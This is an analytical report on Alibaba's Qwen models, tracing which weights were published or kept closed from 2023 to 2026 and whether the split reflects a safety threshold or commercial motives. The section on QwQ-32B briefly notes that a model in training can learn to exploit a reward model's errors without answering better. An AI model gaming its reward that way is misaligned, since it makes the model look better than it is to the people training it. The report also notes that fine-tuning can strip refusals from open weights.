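# Alibaba's Qwen models: many open releases, closed Max flagships, and what the split says about safe release

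## Qwen models, open weights and the Max tier

Qwen is a family of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write and produce code. Alibaba Group, a Chinese internet company based in Hangzhou, has released new versions since 2023. Anyone can download many of them, but Alibaba has usually kept its strongest tier, Max, on its own servers and charged customers for each use. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) reports that before August 2026 customers could reach Max models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. That month Alibaba published a Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, for the first time. In November it released Qwen4-Max as a closed model, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier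 Qwen flagships, but the contrast holds only for Qwen3.8-Max, because the Max models before it were also closed.

Qwen models come in numbered generations (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and so on), most of which include several sizes. Qwen's public code repository lists eight sizes of Qwen3.5, released between 16 February and 2 March 2026, with 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The hosted models have different names. Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud business, separates "commercial models" (Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Flash) from "open source models" in its product catalogue. Max is the largest and strongest hosted tier, above Plus and Flash.

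A hosted Qwen model and a downloadable one can be nearly the same despite having different names. According to Qwen's model card for the downloadable Max-class model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the hosted Qwen3.8-Max builds on that model. The hosted version adds image input, a mode that skips the long reasoning step, a longer default context and built-in tools.

### What a developer can still do after release

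A model's weights are the parameter values it learned in training. Anyone who has the weight files and enough hardware can run the model and modify it. Alibaba and much of the press call models with public weights "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because it doesn't imply that the developer has also published the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can only send requests to the model.

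With a closed model, everything a customer types passes through Alibaba's servers. Alibaba can log it, filter it, and limit or close individual accounts. It can also decide who gets access. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates*, Qwen4-Max-Preview, dated 11 November 2026, was available only through the company's Token Plan. If Alibaba finds a flaw, it can retrain the model or take it offline, and the change reaches every user at once.

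Once Alibaba publishes a model's weights, people can run their own copies, even without an internet connection, and Alibaba never sees their prompts. It can release a better version, but nobody has to install it. Removing the files from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, stops new downloads there but doesn't affect existing copies. Owners of a copy can also train it further, and Qwen recommends several tools for this in its repository. The same technique that teaches a model legal vocabulary can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

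Many people use open-weight models through another company that runs them on its own servers. That host has the control over its customers' use that Alibaba gave up by releasing the weights, but a user it turns away can go to another host.

### Total and active parameters

A Qwen model's name usually includes its size. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token (a word or a piece of one). Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token.

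The gap comes from a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of the network contains many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The published Max-class model has 92 layers with 512 experts in each. In each layer, the router picks 10 of the 512, and one additional expert runs for every token, so the model uses about 4 percent of its weights per token.

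The dimensions on Qwen's model card allow a rough check of those figures. If each expert consists of the usual three matrices of 8,192 by 2,048 numbers, it has about 50 million parameters. The experts in all 92 layers then total almost 2.4 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The 11 experts that run in each layer total about 51 billion across all layers, a little over half of the 95 billion active parameters. Most of the other active parameters are in the attention parts, which relate the tokens of a text to one another and run every time.

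The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes, and so how much the model costs to run. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, because every expert must be available in case the router selects it for the next token.

### How much memory an open model needs

Developers typically publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Users often compress them to 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. At that size, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes (GB), and one with 2.4 trillion takes up 1.2 terabytes (TB), almost ninety times as much.

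Real files are larger, partly because compressed versions keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The 4-bit files in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* are about 16 to 19 GB. *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally, lists a memory requirement of 17 to 19 GB. A top gaming graphics card or a Mac with 24 GB has enough.

*Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a setup guide for the widely used model-serving program vLLM, gives the hardware requirements for the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. The 4-bit versions take up roughly 1.45 to 1.6 TB and need eight data-centre processors with 268 or 288 GB of memory each. The original 16-bit version needs 24 such processors.

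Unsloth also offers a more heavily compressed version of 397 GB, at little more than one bit per weight, and advises at least 450 GB of memory for it. Running it still takes a large workstation or a server, and the compression reduces quality. Unsloth had not finished testing the new formats on Qwen3.8, but in its results from other large models, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 2.58 at about 1.56 bits per weight to 4.49 at about 1.19 bits.

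"Open" describes permission to use a model, but many people with that permission can't run the largest models. Almost any enthusiast can run the 27-billion-parameter model. Only cloud companies, well-funded firms, states and some universities can run a Max-class model themselves, and everyone else has to rent it from one of them. This reduces the number of people who could run such a model entirely unobserved, but not to zero.

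### The licences

Alibaba has published model weights under several kinds of licence. One is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, and is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. eWeek reported in *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* that Qwen3.8-27B is released under this licence.

Alibaba released other models under licences it wrote itself. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement*, which uses Qwen's Chinese name, and its successor, the *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), both require a company to request a separate licence if its commercial product has more than 100 million monthly active users. Few companies besides Alibaba's large rivals are that big. The 2024 agreement also requires anyone who distributes a model trained with Qwen's help to display "Built with Qwen"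 or "Improved using Qwen".

The 2024 agreement contains very little on safety. It has no list of forbidden uses, only a duty to obey applicable laws and regulations, specifically including export controls. Alibaba Cloud disclaims responsibility for the safety of the model and its output, and has no duty to support or update the model. It may end the licence if the user breaches the terms, and the user must then delete the files. The licence also ends if the user sues over intellectual property. Alibaba cannot end the licence because a model proves more dangerous than the company had thought, so even on paper it could not recall a model for that reason.

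The license terms for Qwen2.5-VL, a group of models that take in images as well as text, did not consistently get stricter as the models got more capable. According to *Alibaba's Answer to DeepSeek*, the 3-billion-parameter version was free for non-commercial use only, the 7-billion version had an Apache 2.0 license, and the 72-billion version had the 100-million-user limit. The smallest model had the strictest terms, and it is hard to think of a safety reason for that.

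The published Max-class model has yet another licence. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares it to the very permissive MIT licence, but with attribution required for uses above 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue. These thresholds, too, concern commercial scale.

### China's filing rule

Chinese law might seem a more likely place to find a safety line. The main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued it with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). It took effect on 15 August.

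Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available from AGORA in an unofficial English translation, covers the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers such a service, including through an API. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which presumably include general chatbots with a mass audience.

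The Measures don't specify what the assessment must test. Article 4 sets out the duties of a service, which mostly concern content. Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads obscenity or false information. Other clauses deal with discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. The article also forbids endangering people's physical and psychological well-being, which one could stretch to cover a model that helps somebody make a weapon. The text doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system.

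It is less clear whether publishing weights triggers the filing, because the Measures never mention weights or open-source release. On their plain wording, the filing requirement covers services offered to the mainland public. A file on a download site doesn't seem to be such a service, and a company that builds a public chatbot from the file would itself be the provider. Regulators could take a broader view. But Alibaba offers both its open and closed models to the public through its own services, where the rule applies to both, so the rule can't explain why Alibaba publishes the weights of some models and withholds those of others.

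### Comparing how strong models are

Checking whether the line between open and closed models follows capability requires a way to compare models across time. The most convenient is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and a general category that includes factual knowledge. The index is mostly in English and text-based. None of the tests is designed to measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, so a high score is at best an indirect sign of danger.

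Artificial Analysis also keeps changing the index, replacing tests as models master them, and each major revision changes the scale. VentureBeat reported that the top models dropped from 73 to 50 or below when v4.0 arrived in January 2026. Claude Opus 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored 63 on v4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 6 August, but 51 on v4.3 in September.

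The published Qwen3.8 model scored 40 on v4.3, 11 points behind Claude Opus 5 on the same version. Claude's August score came from an earlier version and isn't comparable. Using it would widen the gap to 23 points, with more than half of that due to the change in tests.

### What the split could mean

The split between Alibaba's open and closed Qwen models shows what the company considers safe to release only if it made the split for safety reasons. In that case, the split would reveal a release threshold, a level of capability above which Alibaba stops publishing weights.

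A company that cared only about revenue would also keep its best model behind a paid service, because customers will pay most for it, and would give away smaller or older models to win over developers. Keeping the strongest model closed therefore fits both accounts. Size doesn't settle the question either, since Stan puts Qwen4-Max at 2.4 trillion parameters, the same total as the model whose weights Alibaba had published three months earlier.

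The record around each release could distinguish between the accounts. It matters whether Alibaba ever named a threshold, whether it tested for dangerous capabilities before publishing, and whether a given set of weights posed marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what other available models already made possible. Timing is also evidence, because new safety findings or a commercial reason may have come just before a closed tier opened or an open one closed.

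## From Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-Max, 2023 to March 2025

Alibaba published the weights of its first Qwen model, Qwen-7B, in August 2023, and those of a 72-billion-parameter model by the end of that year. Releases came faster in 2024. The news list in Qwen's code repository dates the family's first mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE, to 28 March, Qwen2 to 6 June and Qwen2.5 to 19 September. Qwen2 had open models of 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, plus a mixture-of-experts model with 57 billion. Alibaba trained Qwen2 on 7 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion.

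### Qwen2.5 and its seven open sizes

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Qwen team built the new generation. The open models have 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each size Alibaba published a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. Counting compressed copies, more than 100 Qwen2.5 models were available for download. The base models matter for safety because they haven't been trained to refuse requests, so anyone who wants a model without refusals can start from one.

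The team used models from the earlier Qwen2 series to score web text for quality and sort it by subject, then cut back e-commerce, social media and entertainment pages in favour of technology, science and academic writing. Other Qwen2 models wrote synthetic maths, code and general-knowledge texts. The team also removed training passages that overlapped heavily with benchmark questions, which makes the scores below somewhat more credible.

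After pretraining, the team trained the models in three more steps. It first used over a million example answers. It then used about 150,000 pairs of a good and a bad answer to the same question, adjusting the weights to make the good one more likely. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model generated eight answers to each question, a second network called the reward model scored them, and training pushed the model towards the higher-scoring ones.

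The largest open model, Qwen2.5-72B, did well for its size. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has more than five times as many parameters and was then the largest open-weight model that uses every parameter for each token. Qwen2.5-72B beat it on competition maths (83.1 to 73.8 on the MATH test) and on coding (55.5 to 41.6 on LiveCodeBench), but trailed slightly on graduate-level science questions (49.0 to 51.1 on GPQA). These are Alibaba's own figures. If they are right, Qwen2.5-72B was little more capable than the best model people could already download. But it needs much less memory, taking up 36 GB at 4 bits per weight, against about 200 GB for the Llama model.

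Alibaba released five of the seven sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. The 3-billion model had a research licence, and the 72-billion model had Alibaba's own Qwen licence with the 100-million-user limit. *More, Better Open Source Options*, a newsletter article on the release, describes both as needing special arrangements for commercial use, but the 72-billion model needs them only above that limit.

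As with the Qwen2.5-VL licences, a small model had the strictest terms. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 69.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 71.1. Alibaba released the 32-billion model with almost no conditions but limited commercial use of the 72-billion model.

Alibaba also released two specialised models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, alongside the main ones, and added their training data to that of the general models. The vision models, Qwen2.5-VL, followed in January 2025. *Alibaba's Answer to DeepSeek* reports that they scored 73.3 percent on a video-understanding test, against 71.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, also did better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at operating Android phones and desktop programs. Operating a computer is closer to real-world misuse than answering exam questions,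 and Alibaba published the weights of that model too.

### Two closed models that were not clearly stronger

Alibaba kept two Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, on its own servers. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* calls them "proprietary". The report also gives scores for comparing their instruction-tuned versions with those of the open models.

| Test | Turbo (closed) | 32B (open) | 72B (open) | Plus (closed) |
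|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge) | 64.5 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.3 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.8 | 51.2 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 67.1 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Turbo scored lower than the open 32-billion-parameter model on all 13 public benchmarks in the team's main comparison of chat models. It scored slightly higher on a few other tests, such as an in-house test of following Chinese instructions (32.94 to 32.64). Its attractions were its low price and its ability to handle up to a million tokens of text at once, about eight times as many as the open models. Plus beat the open 72-billion-parameter model on 9 of the 13 benchmarks, mostly by less than three points, but scored four points lower on coding.

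A capability threshold can't explain which Qwen models were closed at the end of 2024. One closed model was weaker on most tests than models anyone could download, and the other was about level with the best of them. Turbo and Plus look more like products designed to be cheap to serve, which is a good reason to sell access to them but isn't evidence about whether they were dangerous.

### How the technical report treats safety

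The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* treats safety mainly as one of the qualities that the reward model learned to score. Human and automated labellers compared answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and lack of bias. Harmlessness meant avoiding content that could lead to "illegal, immoral, or harmful behavior". The report describes one general training recipe for the whole generation, with extra training on long documents for Turbo, and does not describe additional safeguards for the open-weight models.

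The only safety scores are for the reward model. It got 92.71 on the safety part of Reward Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. A rival from Nvidia got 95.10. The Qwen team warned that such benchmarks don't accurately predict how good the models trained with a reward model will be, so the score is weak evidence about how Qwen2.5 behaves.

The team tested the released models on knowledge, reasoning, maths, code, languages and long documents. It reported no test of whether they would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, and no measure of how often they refuse harmful requests. It may have run such tests privately, but nothing in the published record links the choice of which weights to release with their results.

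### QwQ-32B: training on answers a program can check

In November 2024 Alibaba released a preview of QwQ-32B ("Qwen with Questions"), a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Alibaba (2025) announced the finished version on 6 March 2025. It was built on the open Qwen2.5-32B and published under Apache 2.0.

Qwen's post on the model describes two stages of reinforcement learning. The first covered only maths and coding. For maths, a verifier compared the model's final answer with the correct one. For code, a server ran the program the model had written and checked whether it passed predefined tests. The reward depended only on these results, not on the steps that led to them, so training strengthened whatever reasoning tended to end in a correct answer.

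This avoids a weakness of the Qwen2.5 recipe. A reward model is a neural network that misjudges some answers, and a model in training can learn to exploit those errors without answering any better. A test suite that either passes or fails is much harder to exploit. However, the model may rarely succeed on hard problems, which leaves it with little to learn from. TechTalks' *Alibaba’s QwQ-32B reasoning model matches DeepSeek-R1, outperforms OpenAI o1-mini* (2025) argues that the method works anyway because pretraining has already given the model enough knowledge to reach some correct answers without human demonstrations.

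Most requests have no answer that a program can check, so Qwen brought back a general reward model for the second stage, along with some rule-based checks. Qwen reported that a small number of training steps improved instruction-following, tool use and "alignment with human preference" without a significant loss in maths and coding. Any training against harmful answers would presumably belong in this stage, but Qwen didn't describe any.

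Accounts differ on the starting point for QwQ-32B. Qwen wrote that it began with a "cold-start checkpoint". In DeepSeek's work, a cold start means first training the model on worked examples of reasoning. *Compact Reasoning*, a newsletter article, says QwQ-32B skipped this step. Qwen's account is the better evidence, though Qwen gave no details of the data.

Alibaba wanted to match DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had published R1's weights on 20 January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *Compact Reasoning* lists the scores Alibaba reported, including those of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI.

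| Test | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.5 | 79.8 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 63.4 | 65.9 | 53.8 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 73.1 | 71.6 | 59.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 66.4 | 60.3 | 62.8 |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a difference of 0.3 points is about a tenth of one problem. On IFEval, QwQ-32B leads by 0.1 points, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which Alibaba's team wrote two months later, lists R1's score on the same test as 83.3 instead of 83.8. The table supports describing QwQ-32B as roughly level with R1, but not as better.

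TechTalks says Alibaba's chart left out stronger models, including OpenAI's full o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, however, o1 is stronger than QwQ-32B on only some benchmarks. It scores higher on LiveBench (75.7) and IFEval (92.6) but five points lower on AIME 2024 (74.3).

The most important difference between QwQ-32B and R1 for release is size. QwQ-32B has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, and Alibaba said it could run on consumer-grade hardware. R1's weights were already public, so people who could afford a server already had access to this level of reasoning. QwQ-32B made it available to people who couldn't, which is a kind of marginal risk that benchmark scores don't measure.

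Alibaba wasn't the first to do this with Qwen weights. Its chart includes a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5-32B further on R1's output. Qwen2.5-32B was under Apache 2.0, so DeepSeek needed no permission. Even if Alibaba had judged a small reasoning model too dangerous to publish, it could no longer have stopped a competitor from building one from Qwen.

### Qwen2.5-Max, available only as a service

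Qwen released Qwen2.5-Max in late January 2025, about a week after R1. Its launch post describes a large mixture-of-experts model pretrained on over 20 trillion tokens, then trained further on example answers and human feedback. Customers could use it on the Qwen Chat website or through Alibaba Cloud, where the API version was named qwen-max-2025-01-25. The team did not publish the model's weights or parameter count.

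The team wrote at the start of the post that much of what the field knew about training very large models had become public only with the recent release of DeepSeek V3, the open-weight model on which R1 is based. It also said it couldn't compare its base model with those behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because their makers kept them private. Outsiders likewise couldn't examine the base model of Qwen2.5-Max. They could test the chat model through the API, but for the base model they had to rely on Alibaba's own results.

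Analytics Vidhya, a data-science website, reproduced the base-model scores. Qwen2.5-Max beat the open Qwen2.5-72B on all 11 tests, by about six points on average. The gap was under two points on MMLU, an older and easier knowledge test, but 10.9 points on MMLU-Pro (69.0 to 58.1) and 12.5 on one of the coding tests.

The coding part of that comparison is doubtful. Analytics Vidhya lists Qwen2.5-72B at 64.6 on HumanEval and 72.6 on MBPP, two tests of short programming tasks, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives 59.1 and 84.7. On the report's figure, the open model beats Max on MBPP, 84.7 to 80.6. The general knowledge and maths figures match in both sources, so the margin there isn't affected.

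Neowin, a technology news site, reported that the Max chat model scored 76.1 on MMLU-Pro, 60.1 on GPQA-Diamond and 89.4 on Arena-Hard. Alibaba's own reports gave the open 72-billion-parameter chat model 71.1, 49.0 and 81.2. Max's lead of 5 to 11 points was much larger than Plus's. Max was the first closed Qwen model of this generation that was clearly stronger than the open ones, so it is the first that a release threshold could explain keeping closed.

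According to Alibaba Cloud, Max also ranked seventh overall and first in maths and coding on Chatbot Arena, an outside leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

Qwen2.5-Max was a strong model, but others had already published the weights of models that matched or beat it on some of the tests most relevant to misuse. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5 on GPQA-Diamond, 11 points above Max, and 92.3 on Arena-Hard, 3 points above. The comparison favours R1 because it reasons at length before answering and Max does not. But someone looking for help with difficult science could use whichever model worked better, and R1 was free to download. In March, Alibaba released open weights of its own for QwQ-32B, which scored 73.1 on LiveBench. Neowin gives 62.2 for Max on the same benchmark, though possibly on a different edition.

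Commercial motives explain Alibaba's decision to keep Max closed more easily than dangerous capabilities do, since it is hard to see what harm the closure prevented. Max was the best general model Alibaba had to sell, and it came out while DeepSeek was drawing worldwide attention. Qwen's launch post doesn't explain why the weights were private or mention safety, though it ends with the hope that future models will "transcend human intelligence".

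### The promise to open Max

Less than a month later, on 24 February 2025, the Qwen team introduced QwQ-Max-Preview, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Max. In its post, the team said it planned to publish the weights of both QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max under Apache 2.0 "soon".

According to its first line, QwQ-Max-Preview wrote the post, and the model's reasoning is printed above each passage. The model does not seem to have made up the promise, because the printed reasoning lists open-sourcing under Apache 2.0 among the points the team had asked it to include. The team also published the text under its own name. The Standard's *Alibaba releases early edition of newest AI model* reported the plan as the development team's announcement.

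Alibaba was promising to release its strongest model on looser terms than Qwen2.5-72B, since Apache 2.0 has no user limit. In the post, it set no test that the model had to pass before release, and its reasons for publishing were all about developers: collaboration, customisation, and new uses from education to software agents. It also promised smaller reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B, that people could run on their own devices.

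Alibaba opened QwQ-32B ten days later but did not open the Max models. Lv reported in 2026 that Qwen3.8-Max would be the first Max model Alibaba opened, so neither QwQ-Max nor Qwen2.5-Max had been opened in the intervening year and a half. Alibaba doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it dropped the plan.

The promise is still useful evidence about why Alibaba kept Max closed in January 2025. A company that thought the weights were too dangerous to release would hardly offer them a month later under a licence it can't revoke, unless it had learned something reassuring in between, and Qwen reported nothing like that. It is less clear why the promise was broken. The team could have found a safety problem after February, but it never said so, and Alibaba went on publishing strong reasoning models. Revenue is the more obvious explanation, though an imperfect one, because the old Max was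 worth less as a product once Qwen3 arrived at the end of April 2025, and giving it away would have cost Alibaba less than in February.

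## Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, April 2025 to February 2026

Alibaba published the Qwen3 models on 29 April 2025, two months after the Qwen team had promised to open Qwen2.5-Max. The Max weights stayed private, but the new release made them less important. Its largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, it scores 62.9 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and 96.1 on Arena-Hard when it answers without reasoning first. Neowin reported scores of 60.1 and 89.4 for Qwen2.5-Max. Both sets of scores come from Alibaba and the test conditions may have differed, but the open model looks at least as strong as the closed one. If Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max private because of its capabilities, it apparently released an equally capable model openly within three months.

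### Eight sizes under one licence

Six of the eight Qwen3 models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for each token. They have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, are mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba released all eight under Apache 2.0.

The team pretrained the models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, twice as much text as for Qwen2.5. Older Qwen models supplied trillions of those tokens. Qwen2.5-VL extracted text from PDF documents, and Qwen2.5 cleaned it up. Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder also generated textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code.

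The new base models perform about as well as Qwen2.5 base models of roughly twice their size. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-72B on 10 of the team's 15 benchmarks. Alibaba had restricted commercial use of Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, and seven months later it released a model of similar strength without that restriction.

The table shows some of the team's scores for the finished models, with two rivals for comparison. "Direct" means the model answered without reasoning first.

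| Test | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, direct | Qwen3-4B, thinking | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.1 | 62.9 | 55.9 | 71.5 | 84.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 81.5 | 24.7 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 70.7 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 64.3 | 70.4 |
| BFCL v3 (calling software tools) | 70.8 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 56.9 | 62.9 |
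| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 95.6 | 96.1 | 76.6 | 92.3 | 96.4 |

Qwen3-235B beat DeepSeek-R1 on 17 of 23 benchmarks with about a third of the parameters. The gains were in maths, coding and tool use. It was no better at science, so it gave people little help with difficult chemistry or biology that R1 didn't already offer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 13 points ahead on science.

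The small models arguably changed more. Qwen3-4B takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits per weight, small enough for an ordinary laptop, and it came within five points of R1 on AIME 2025. It trailed R1 by almost 16 points on GPQA-Diamond, perhaps because a small model has less room to store facts.

### The thinking switch and the thinking budget

In thinking mode, a Qwen3 model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, as QwQ-32B does. Users can turn this mode off with a short command in the prompt, whereas before Qwen3 they had to switch models.

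The team trained both behaviours into one model in four stages. It first trained the model on examples of long reasoning that QwQ-32B had generated for problems with checkable answers, after removing those that reached a wrong answer, repeated themselves or looked like guesswork. It then ran reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems whose answers a program could verify. Over 170 training steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The third stage used a mixture of reasoned and direct answers to train the model to respond to the switch. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

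Users can also set a thinking budget, a cap on the length of the reasoning. When the model reaches the cap, the software running it stops the reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer from what it has so far. The model could handle this without specific training once it had learned both modes.

Scores in maths, coding and science rose smoothly as the team raised the reasoning budget, and the team expected further gains beyond 32,000 tokens. This makes it harder to judge whether a model is safe to publish. Anyone who downloads the model can choose how long it reasons, so a safety test at one budget could underestimate what it can do at a larger one.

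Combining the modes lowered Qwen3-32B's thinking scores, which fell during the last two stages from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench. The team accepted the loss in April for the sake of versatility, but changed its mind in July. Nebius (2025), a cloud company that hosts Qwen models, quotes the team as saying that it would train separate models "so we can get the best quality possible".

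### How the large models taught the small ones

The team put only its larger models through all four stages. It trained five of the dense models and Qwen3-30B-A3B by distillation from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B instead. The smaller model, or student, first trained on answers that the larger model, or teacher, had written in both modes. Then the student wrote its own answers, and the team adjusted its weights so that, at each token, the probabilities it assigned to the possible next tokens moved closer to the teacher's.

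To test this, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first step and trained it further with either reinforcement learning or distillation. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time and brought the model's AIME 2024 score to 67.6, while distillation took 1,800 hours and brought it to 74.4. Distillation probably did better because the teacher gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning only rewards or penalises a whole answer.

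Alibaba published both the teachers and the students, so anyone else can use the same method. The method needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, which a paid service usually doesn't return but anyone running the weights can read. Publishing a strong model therefore also makes it cheaper for others to build small ones, including ones Alibaba might not have chosen to release.

### What the technical report leaves out

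The main text of the *Qwen3 Technical Report* uses the word "safety" only for a label on training data. The team annotated over 30 trillion tokens for educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. The report doesn't explain what counted as unsafe or whether the team removed such text.

The Qwen2.5 report includes harmlessness among the qualities that the reward model learned to score, but the Qwen3 report has no equivalent. Its section on the last training stage lists five aims: following instructions, following formats, matching human preferences, using tools and handling specialised tasks. It defines matching preferences as making the model more helpful, engaging and pleasant in style. The report's "alignment" benchmarks measure instruction-following, writing and users' likely preferences, but not whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

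The main text also includes no tests of whether the models would help someone make a weapon or break into a network, no refusal rates, and no explanation of why Alibaba considered all eight sizes safe to publish. The team may have trained the models to refuse harmful requests without reporting it, since the human preference data behind its reward model could have included such cases. But Alibaba published stronger models than in 2024 with less information about their safety.

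### The releases that followed

| Date | Model | Parameters (total / active) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3, eight sizes | 0.6 billion to 235 billion / 22 billion | open |
| 21 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 235 billion / 22 billion | open |
| 22 July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct | 480 billion / 35 billion | open |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 235 billion / 22 billion | open |
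| 30 and 31 July 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, Instruct and Thinking | 30 billion / 3 billion | open |
| 6 August 2025 | Qwen3-4B-2507, Instruct and Thinking | 4 billion | open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 billion / 3 billion | open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 235 billion / 22 billion | open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 30 billion / 3 billion | open |
| 23 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | over 1 trillion / undisclosed | closed |
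| October 2025 (technical report) | Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | open |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | undisclosed | closed |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion / 17 billion | open |

The July models have "2507" in their names, for the year and month. "Instruct" models answer directly, and "Thinking" models always reason first. VentureBeat reported that the 235-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 83.0 on MMLU-Pro and 51.8 on LiveCodeBench, up from 75.2 and 32.9 for its April predecessor. These are large gains for three months' work on a model of the same size.

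Qwen3-Coder is a model for software agents, programs that work through multi-step tasks by running commands and reading the results. According to gihyo.jp's *Alibabaエージェントを活用するコーディングのためのオープンモデル「Qwen3-Coder」発表* (2025), a Japanese news report, Alibaba pretrained the model on 7.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of them code, then used reinforcement learning in which the model's code was run to check it. Alibaba said the model was comparable to Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that can work through an unfamiliar codebase is useful for attacking software as well as writing it, so a developer with a release threshold for hacking would probably have examined this model most closely. Alibaba published the weights with the announcement. VentureBeat reported that the models Alibaba released that week were under Apache 2.0.

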